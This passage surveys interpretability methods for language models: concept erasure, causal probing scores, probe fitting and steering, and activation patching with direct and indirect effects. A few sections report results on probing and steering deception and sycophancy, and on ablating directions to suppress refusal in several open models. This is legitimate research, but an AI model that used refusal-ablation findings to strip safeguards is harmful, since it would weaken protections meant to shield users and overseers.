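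The surviving copy may be nonlinear, like the gender information that the MLP recovered from GloVe. Later layers contain nonlinear steps, so they may be able to use it. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can remove all nonlinear traces of a concept without other damage, unless we know in detail how the data arose. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, come closer to this goal by repeatedly training a nonlinear probe and moving each activation to make the probe less accurate, but only along directions in which nearby natural activations also vary. Across 119 settings, their strongest version left less of the concept decodable than earlier methods did for the same damage to other concepts. These scores come from probes on the edited activations and don't measure how the edits change a network's output.

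Later layers can also restore erased information. After Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. After erasure in the second half of the network, accuracy was 17 to 46 points below normal. Backup heads perform a related kind of repair by taking over when another attention head is removed.

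*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* shows that a null result can be misleading. The model estimates a galaxy's redshift from its brightness and an image. Replacing the image with a compact one of equal brightness cut the share of variance the model explained from 93% to 56%, so it clearly uses the galaxy's spatial extent. One attention head encoded spatial extent better than any other in its block, but ablating that head barely changed the estimates because other heads carried the same information. When the researchers erased spatial extent from the whole block's output, it could be decoded again one layer later.

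Later layers can restore a concept erased at a single layer, so *LEACE* erases it at every layer. It fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, runs the next layer on the edited activations, fits another eraser there, and continues to the top. Doing this for part of speech raised the prediction loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser, which ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. The model clearly depends on information removed by these edits, but the size of the effect depends as much on the eraser as on the model.

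### Removing a value or replacing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed checking an edit before interpreting its effects. Their framework mainly scores edits on completeness and selectivity, each from 0 to 1. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target concept. After a removal, a probe should give every value of the concept equal probability, and after an edit that installs a new value, it should give that value a probability of 1. Selectivity measures how little the edit changed other concepts, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing has zero reliability despite perfect selectivity.

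The probes that do the scoring, called validation probes, must be independent of the edit. Canby and colleagues trained them on separate sentences, chosen so that the number of the subject was uncorrelated with the number of a distracting noun (as in "the boy with the keys"). These are the scores for edits to subject number in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
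|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | installs the opposite value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | installs the opposite value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the gap between them comes from the type of edit. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has no clear target. "Boy" can become "boys", but no English noun lacks a number, so no real sentence produces the activation that removal is meant to create. The low completeness scores should be read cautiously for the same reason. A score of 0.33 means that the validation probe gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. It doesn't show whether that was the original value, and the probe might be confident but wrong when the activations are unfamiliar.

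Installing a value also allows a more specific prediction. If BERT uses subject number, it should now choose the wrong verb, whereas general damage would leave it choosing at random. With AlterRep, accuracy fell from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings, which is much stronger evidence of use than a fall to 50% would be. However, AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three layers, and the nonlinear edits did better in the first nine.

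Recent work has mostly accepted these points. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and all four methods it compares set the property to a specific value. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, and not for gender or occupation. Amini and colleagues change the input sentence instead of the activations, because it is often impossible to ensure that an edit to an activation affects only the intended property. However, a changed sentence affects every layer at once, so this method can't show which site the network relies on.

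### What each result permits one to infer

Removing a component can also hurt a model's performance when probes barely decode the concept. In the astronomy model, probes could decode dust only weakly at any location, yet ablating one head removed most of the benefit of adding images, especially for the dustiest galaxies. None of the operations the researchers tested explained what the head computes. The table includes cases like this, where researchers removed a component or subspace without having decoded the concept from it.

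| | Removal harms the task | Removal does not harm the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept decodable** | The network probably uses something that was removed. This supports use of the concept if the damage exceeds that of a random edit of equal size, the errors fit the concept, and correlated information can't explain them. | The network doesn't need the removed encoding at this site for this task. It may still use another copy, a nonlinear encoding, or information that later layers restore. |
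| **Concept not decodable** | The removed part matters, but nothing yet links it to the concept. The probe may be too weak, or the part may do something else. | There is no evidence of use at this site. The case against use is stronger if nonlinear probes also fail, but the network may use the concept elsewhere. |

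## Does the way a probe is fitted change what it finds?

Many directions can decode the same concept. Two of them can separate the same examples about equally well even though they are almost at right angles and patching along them has very different effects on the output. If patching along a probe's direction does nothing, the reason may be how the researcher fitted the probe.

### Weights that cancel noise

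In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers not to treat a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something, a mistake that could lead a surgeon to cut the wrong tissue.

One of their examples has two recording channels and two experimental conditions. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. Channel 2 averages zero in both, so by itself it says nothing about the condition. The noise in the two channels has the covariance matrix

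$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear classifier has weights $\Sigma_W^{-1}(3, 0)$, which point along $(1, 2)$. It gives channel 2, which is uninformative, twice the weight of channel 1, which is informative, because the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions. Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the gap between the conditions at 3.

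Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the channels a pattern. For a filter $w$ that extracts one signal, the pattern is

$$a \propto \Sigma w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the example this gives $(1, 0)$, which is channel 1 alone. For a least-squares probe, $w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(h, z)$, so multiplying by $\Sigma$ leaves $\text{Cov}(h, z)$. With a two-class label, this points along the difference between the class averages. The mean difference is therefore the pattern that belongs to the least-squares filter. The two point the same way only in special cases, such as when all the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally.

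Suppose the two channels were coordinates in a network whose output is channel 1. The concept raises channel 1 by 3 and doesn't change channel 2. Patching the average change along the filter would raise channel 1 by only 0.6, and would raise channel 2 by 1.2, about three standard deviations.

Filters and patterns differ widely in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the two for 150 probes and found a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). The patterns were nearly identical to the mean differences, with a cosine of 0.99. The filters also depended more on the sample than the patterns did. Among five versions of each probe, fitted on overlapping parts of the data, the two least similar filters had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared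 with 0.99 for the patterns.

A pattern doesn't show what the network uses either. Weichwald and colleagues point out that when an experimenter randomises the stimulus, a pattern identifies the brain activity that the stimulus affects, and this activity need not cause a response. Likewise, the mean difference over well-matched inputs shows how the concept changes an activation, but later layers may not use most of that change.

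### Why least squares favours quiet directions

A probe would cancel noise even with unlimited training data. With limited data, least squares has a second problem, which Emneby and colleagues derive from the formula for the probe's weights.

Because coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, the total squared error splits into a separate problem for each component. Let $h_j$ be example $j$'s coordinate along one component and $z_j$ its label, both with their averages subtracted. The weight $w$ on a component minimises

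$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w h_j - z_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is zero in ordinary least squares and positive in ridge regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum h_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum h_j z_j$, and dividing by the number of examples $n$ gives the formula quoted earlier:

$$w = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, z)}{\text{Var}(h) + \lambda/n}.$$

Consider a component that has nothing to do with the concept. In a finite sample, its covariance with the label is still not exactly zero. Its typical size is $\sigma_h \sigma_z / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_z$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the label. Without a penalty, the weight then has a typical size of

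$$\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_h \sqrt{n}},$$

which grows without limit as the component's variation shrinks.

With 8,000 examples and $\sigma_z = 1$, an unpenalised probe gives an unrelated component a weight of about 0.011 if the component's standard deviation is 1, and about 11 if it is 0.001. This difference is hard to see in the probe's predictions, because the weight times the standard deviation is about 0.011 for both components, so each changes a typical prediction equally little. But the probe's direction depends only on the weights, so the low-variance component contributes a thousand times as much to it as the other. A ridge penalty of 10,000 adds 1.25 to each denominator, which reduces the weights to about 0.005 and 0.00001.

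When the penalty is very large, differences in variance between components barely affect the weights, and each weight becomes nearly proportional to its component's covariance with the label. For a two-class label, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the class means. A component that varies a lot but has no covariance with the label still gets no weight, so ridge regression doesn't simply favour the components that vary most.

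### Birth years and a toy transformer

In the birth-year experiment, Emneby and colleagues compared directions from an ordinary least-squares probe, ridge probes with different penalties, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains on the outcomes of patches. They fitted all of them at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B and used 8,000 names of people born in the twentieth century. Decoding loss is the squared error in predicting a person's birth year, scaled so that always guessing the average scores 1. Intervention loss is, as before, the squared error in the predicted decade after a swap.

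They ran a similar comparison on a four-layer transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor of this process tracks the probability of each hidden state. The researchers trained the probe to decode these probabilities and could calculate the correct output for any edit to them.

| Network | Direction | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
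|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 29° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe with the lowest decoding loss had by far the highest intervention loss. On birth years, the ridge probe roughly halved the intervention loss from 13.7 with no edit, coming close to DAS, even though it was fitted only to decode.

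The variances partly explain why swaps along the least-squares direction had no effect. A swap moves the activation by the difference between two people's coordinates, and in Llama these differences are typically about 20 times smaller along the least-squares direction than along the DAS direction. So the test shows that the model doesn't rely on the variation that normally occurs along the least-squares direction. A much larger push might still change the output, but that would be evidence that the direction can be used to edit the output, not that the model relies on it.

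The least-squares probe may combine many components that have no effect separately but do together. Emneby and colleagues tested this by using DAS to search for an effective direction among combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights, and found none. Those components held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the test is incomplete. The ridge probe did not succeed just by favoring high-variance components, because it largely ignored the one with the highest variance in Llama (25,570).

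Researchers usually guard against a bad fit by scoring the probe on examples it has not seen. This check exposed the problem in Llama. When the researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the names, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 on those names to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The check failed in the toy transformer, where the least-squares probe had a loss of 0.00043 on held-out sequences and the ridge probe had a loss of 0.0049. A researcher choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the least-squares probe, which was inert.

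Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation there, because the main toy experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The least-squares probe still put 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, so small that it could be rounding error. Emneby and colleagues don't say where that direction's covariance with the target comes from, but the least-squares formula inflates a small covariance whatever its source.

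The study covers one language model and continuous targets, while most probes are logistic classifiers. The researchers chose the ridge penalty from about a dozen candidates by intervention loss, so the successful ridge probe used some causal information. The theory shows only why unpenalised probes tend to go wrong, and doesn't guarantee that a penalised one will find a direction the network uses. *RAPTOR* (2026) fits logistic probes for steering and tunes a similar penalty on validation data without running interventions. The toy transformer suggests that tuning this way could select the wrong direction.

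### Between the probe and the mean difference

For two-class concepts, Sadeghi and Becker varied a similar penalty from near zero to infinity, where the probe's direction becomes the difference between the class means. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class. Detection peaked at 0.96–0.98, with the penalty equal or close to the average variance within a class, and fell to 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with penalties 10 to 316 times as large.

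For sentiment, the best intermediate direction steered the models 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference did. When the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, this gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. The best direction for detection still differed from the best one for steering in every case.

Logistic probes are not always best for detection, nor are mean differences always best for steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To measure steering, they edited the model's activations on a transcript while it judged whether the transcript showed a behaviour. A score of 1 means the edit moved the judgement as far as a real example of the behaviour would.

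The rule held for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations. On real conversations, the logistic probe detected high stakes with an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.737 for the mean difference. In steering at double the normal strength, the mean difference scored 1.34 and the logistic direction scored 0.32. Steering changed the model's judgement of the conversations but had little effect on the text it wrote.

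For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the order reversed. A mean difference taken at the last token detected best, and a logistic probe that learned which tokens to weight steered best. The sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word. For steering, Bajwa and Poesio averaged the mean difference over the whole reply, which diluted that word, and they never tried the last-token version. The reversal may therefore reflect the choice of tokens more than the two ways of fitting a direction.

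A probe can also be fitted using the layers above it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) calculated how strongly the output responds to small movements in each direction, for 50 concepts in four models. The sensitivity was concentrated in roughly 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Mean differences had 26% more effect on the output than probe directions of the same length. Restricting probes to sensitive directions improved median steering performance by 17–118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by 3%. Unlike an ordinary probe, one fitted this way would change if somebody replaced the layers above it.

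### Detecting, steering and silencing

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a small independent 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, adds a third use of a direction, which it calls silencing. The experimenter ablates the direction at every token and checks whether the behaviour becomes less common. The study compared mean differences with logistic probes for refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy.

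Every direction could steer, in the sense that a stronger push produced a larger change in behaviour. Silencing gave mixed results:

| Model and behaviour | Mean difference silences? | Logistic probe silences? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, refusals rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | Not at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

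The post's explanation is that the mean difference includes every average difference between the two sets of examples. If the refused requests are also longer or more formal, the direction includes length and formality too, and removing it may leave the part that causes refusal mostly intact. A filter can cancel such differences, so the noise cancellation that Haufe and colleagues described could be an advantage here.

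To test this, the author removed the component that varied most within each class and computed the mean difference again. In Gemma-2, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.54 with the old one, and removing the new direction cut refusals by 17 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the direction did not change. The author then proposed using this cosine to choose between the two directions. With a threshold of 0.80, the procedure found a direction that suppressed the behaviour in 17 of 22 cases and correctly flagged the other 5. But the author chose the threshold using the same data and doubts that it would transfer to other behaviours.

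The post's text doesn't match its table in two places. The text reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for detection, but the table gives 0.49, which is chance, for the mean difference in Mistral. The text also refers to four model families, but the table covers three. The post treats silencing as the only proof that a direction controls a behaviour, which is too strong because, as the erasure experiments showed, a model may keep a second copy of the information or restore it in later layers. The post acknowledges this possibility.

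### Probes for reading and probes for control

Even with the same fitting method, the activations used for training can change how well a probe's direction steers the model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an interface that shows what the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B has inferred about its user and lets the user change it. They trained two sets of logistic probes on the same synthetic conversations. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and used the activation at its last token. The control probes used the activation at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer a request.

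They steered with both kinds of probe on 30 questions per attribute, moving the activations the same distance with each. They counted an edit as a success if GPT-4 could match each of two answers to the right type of user.

| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Control probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
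| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The less accurate probe steered better for all four attributes, although the gap was only one to four questions out of 30. The edits could also change factual claims. The chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

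Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because their training activations came from a variety of user requests rather than the single task of naming an attribute. The position of the edit may also matter. The researchers edited activations at the last token of the input, where the control probes had been trained, while the reading probes had been trained on a sentence that does not appear in an ordinary chat.

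## What does activation patching estimate?

A patching experiment produces a number, usually a change in the logit difference, and researchers use it to rank the parts of a network by importance. The number estimates either the pure indirect effect (PIE) or the total indirect effect (TIE), depending on which run the researcher edits. For one well-studied attention head, the PIE is almost nine times the TIE.

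### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought these effects to language models through a study of gender bias. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. They measure effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is

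$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

To split this effect for a mediator $z$, such as one neuron at the word "nurse", they need two more runs. If $y$ is the ratio, the two parts are

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1.$$

The subscript on $z$ shows which sentence supplies the neuron's value. The indirect effect here is the PIE because the prompt stays at its baseline.

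Vig and colleagues report these two effects as averages over many prompts. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of the individual neurons add up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once has an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap may come from measuring a ratio. If two neurons each triple the ratio and together multiply it by nine, each has an effect of $3 - 1 = 2$, but their joint effect is 8 rather than 4. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add up exactly. For attention heads, which were tested on other sentences, the sum of the separate effects was within 12% of the joint effect in every model.

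For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the network is far from linear. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used the TIE instead of the PIE, on a log-odds scale. Because the TIE includes the interaction, it and the direct effect always add up to exactly the total effect, so this sum is not evidence that the interaction is small.

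### Choosing what to patch

Mueller and colleagues' survey compares mediators such as layers, neurons, attention heads and directions. The main trade-off is between how fine-grained a mediator is and how many candidates there are to test. A network has few layers, so even slow methods can test them all, but a layer's output contains so much information that an effect there explains little. Neurons are precise and easy to list, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads are popular because they are much fewer than neurons and carry information between words, though most also have several functions. Directions can match a concept more closely than layers, neurons or heads, but there are infinitely many, and finding one requires a probe or another tool outside the network.

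When the possible mediators can be listed, researchers usually patch each one in turn and keep those with the largest indirect effects. This takes one run per candidate and prompt, which is feasible for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But $n$ components form $2^n$ groups, which is too many to patch in turn, so most studies score components one at a time and use the scores to choose a group.

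### Noising and denoising

Patching usually starts from a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Noising edits the clean run by giving one component its value from the corrupted run. Denoising edits the corrupted run by restoring one component's clean value. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two methods estimate different quantities. With $x$ for the clean prompt and $x^*$ for the corrupted one, these are:

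| Method | Base run | Source run | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | $Y_x - Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}}$ | TIE |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | $Y_{x^*,\,M_x} - Y_{x^*}$ | PIE |

The earlier network with two copies of a concept shows the difference. When the output is the smaller of the two copies, noising one copy lowers the output by 1 and denoising it leaves the output unchanged, so the interaction is $+1$. When the output is the larger of the two, only denoising changes it, and the interaction is $-1$. Heimersheim and Nanda earlier described these cases as AND and OR circuits.

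The names again vary between papers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the TIE the natural indirect effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name for the same experiment, which puts a corrupted component into a clean run, but treats the clean prompt as the baseline. In Pearl's terms, this is the PIE of the reverse change, which equals the TIE with its sign flipped.

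### The route around every component

Patching an attention head changes only that head's contribution to the residual stream. The rest of the stream, including the outputs of the other heads in the same layer, still comes from the base prompt and reaches the later layers without passing through the patched head. Every component of a transformer has such a bypass.

Let $m$ and $m^*$ be the head's output on the clean and the corrupted prompt, let $r$ and $r^*$ be everything else in the stream at that point, and let $\Psi$ be the function that the later layers compute from the sum. Then

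$$\text{TIE} = \Psi(r + m) - \Psi(r + m^*), \qquad \text{PIE} = \Psi(r^* + m) - \Psi(r^* + m^*).$$

Both formulas move the head's output by the same amount, $\delta_M = m - m^*$. They do so at two places in the space of activations that lie $\delta_B = r - r^*$ apart. If the output responds to $\delta_M$ equally at both places, the two effects are equal. Otherwise the slope has changed along the way, and adding up the changes in slope gives

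$$\text{TIE} - \text{PIE} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram with the four runs at its corners. The interaction can therefore be no larger than the size of the head's change, times the size of the bypass's change, times the greatest curvature of the later layers in that region. It is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively, as a linear network would.

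The formula predicts that noising and denoising should give similar results when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by TIE and by PIE for several tasks. When the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. It was about 0.51 for two tasks with less similar prompts, and on those tasks it fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. A rank correlation gives heads with tiny effects as much weight as important ones, so part of the disagreement may come from heads that hardly matter.

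The problem is easy to miss in artificial tests. Researchers often check patching methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because the function of each part is known exactly. Of 129 such programs, 99 had practically no interaction for any component. The compiler stores each variable in its own subspace, so the effects of a component and its bypass mostly add.

### The heads that name the indirect object

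GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads reduce the name mover heads' attention to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and eight backup name movers take over if the main ones fail.

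Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence but used three new names, so no name occurred twice. They measured the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. The table shows seven heads, with their rank among the 144 in brackets. L9H9 means layer 9, head 9.

| Head | Type | PIE | Interaction | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
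| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 | 0.45 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

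Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run, which is called noising, lowers the logit difference by only 0.29. Researchers who used only noising, currently the more common method, would rank eleven heads as more important than L9H9. They would also conclude that L9H6, one of the three main name movers, harms the task.

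Denoising fails on different heads. L8H6 has the largest TIE, but restoring it in a corrupted run has no effect. This head turns attention away from a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. The prompt also doesn't contain "Mary", so the name movers couldn't copy it wherever they attended. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have the same problem. All nine are in the top 26 by TIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE.

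Using more similar prompts makes the two rankings agree more closely without making them correct. When the researchers corrupted the prompt by swapping its two names, the rank correlation rose to 0.919. But all four induction heads, which had been detectable only through the interaction, were then outside the top 26 under noising. These included L5H5, which had previously ranked second under noising. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so the swap presumably hardly changes what these heads do.

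For 22 of the 26 heads, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so even a precise estimate of the mean may be a poor guide to the PIE on most individual prompts.

### From single heads to groups

Corrupting all 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. The larger edit caused the smaller drop in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

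The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. When the circuit is intact, corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. Researchers often test whether a circuit is complete by ablating everything outside it, which measures only the first of these two effects.

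In general, the effect of corrupting a group is the sum of its members' TIEs plus a separate interaction for every subgroup of two or more. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million such subgroups. For two components $A$ and $B$, the extra term is

$$\text{effect of both} - \text{TIE}(A) - \text{TIE}(B).$$

A negative value means each component matters less once the other is corrupted, as in a chain where one supplies the other's input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that detect the repetition. A positive value suggests that each component can partly compensate for the other. In a different task, in which GPT-2 must complete a year with a later one, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216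 more than the sum of the separate effects.

### Backup heads and self-repair

A component can have a small TIE because it does little, or because other components make up for its loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* found the backup name movers by knocking out the main name movers together and looking for heads whose contribution grew.

Only some of the eight fit that description when retested. Corrupting L10H2 reduced task performance by 0.05 in the normal model and by 0.31 once the three main name movers were corrupted. With the same name movers corrupted, L11H2 switched from harming performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, even though all three have a negative interaction in the single-head results. A negative interaction therefore shows that some other part of the model reduces a head's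 effect, but not which part. The retest isn't a strict replication, because the original study replaced heads with averages and selected the backups by their direct effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

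Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the ablated layer's own contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs, so the "repair" was mostly weaker suppression rather than another attention head taking over.

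*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, although it may contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components even without dropout, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

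Self-repair makes a null result from patching weaker evidence, as it does for erasure, because later layers may have compensated for the edit. To find out whether they did, the researcher has to prevent those layers from changing in response to the edit.

### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced, limits the edit to chosen connections. The researcher saves the activations of a clean run, changes what one component sends to one receiver, and freezes everything else at its saved value. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes this as intervening on an arrow of the causal graph instead of a node.

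An invented network with the same layout as an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows the difference. The first layer computes $f_0(x) = 2x$ and adds it to the input, giving $A = x + f_0(x)$. The second layer computes $f_1(A) = A^2$, and the output is $A + f_1(A)$. On the clean input $x = 1$, this gives $3 + 9 = 12$. On the corrupted input $x = 0$, $f_0$ is 0. The researcher can put that 0 in three places:

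| What receives the corrupted $f_0$ | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Everything downstream | $1 + 1 = 2$ | 10 |
| Only the final sum | $1 + 9 = 10$ | 2 |
| Only the second layer | $3 + 1 = 4$ | 8 |

The first layer thus has a direct effect of 2 on the output and an effect of 8 through the second layer.

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching can't. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component $A$ either affects the output only through $B$, or affects it directly while $B$ strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the direct path from $A$ to the output has an effect only in the second case. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used path patching to trace one head's behaviour on logical syllogisms back to four earlier heads, which were then identified as induction heads from their attention patterns.

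Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths, so researchers can test a whole explanation by corrupting every path that is supposed to be unimportant. They tested a standard account of how a two-layer transformer repeats a phrase it has seen before, in which a head in the first layer supplies an induction head in the second. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter and 100% means the same loss as the uncorrupted network on every token. Adding the paths through first-layer heads that attend to the current word raised the score to 48.6%. The standard account was partly right, but it left out paths that the network uses.

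### Controlled or natural

Freezing later components makes the edited component the cause and the frozen components the mediators. McGrath and colleagues, for example, use "total effect" for the effect of ablating a component and letting the rest respond. If the prompt is treated as the cause instead, the same number is an indirect effect, because the component lies between the prompt and the output.

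As before, the result for one prompt is always a controlled direct effect, and the name of the average depends on the frozen values:

| Later components frozen at | Average over prompts |
|---|---|
| Each prompt's own values before the edit | Natural direct effect |
| One constant for all prompts, such as zero or a mean | Controlled direct effect at that constant |
| Values drawn at random from other prompts | "Standardized" direct effect |

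The last name comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), where the mediator's values are drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. The natural effect is the special case in which that distribution is the one the mediator would have at baseline. Path patching, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define it, keeps each prompt's own values on the unpatched paths, so it belongs in the first row.

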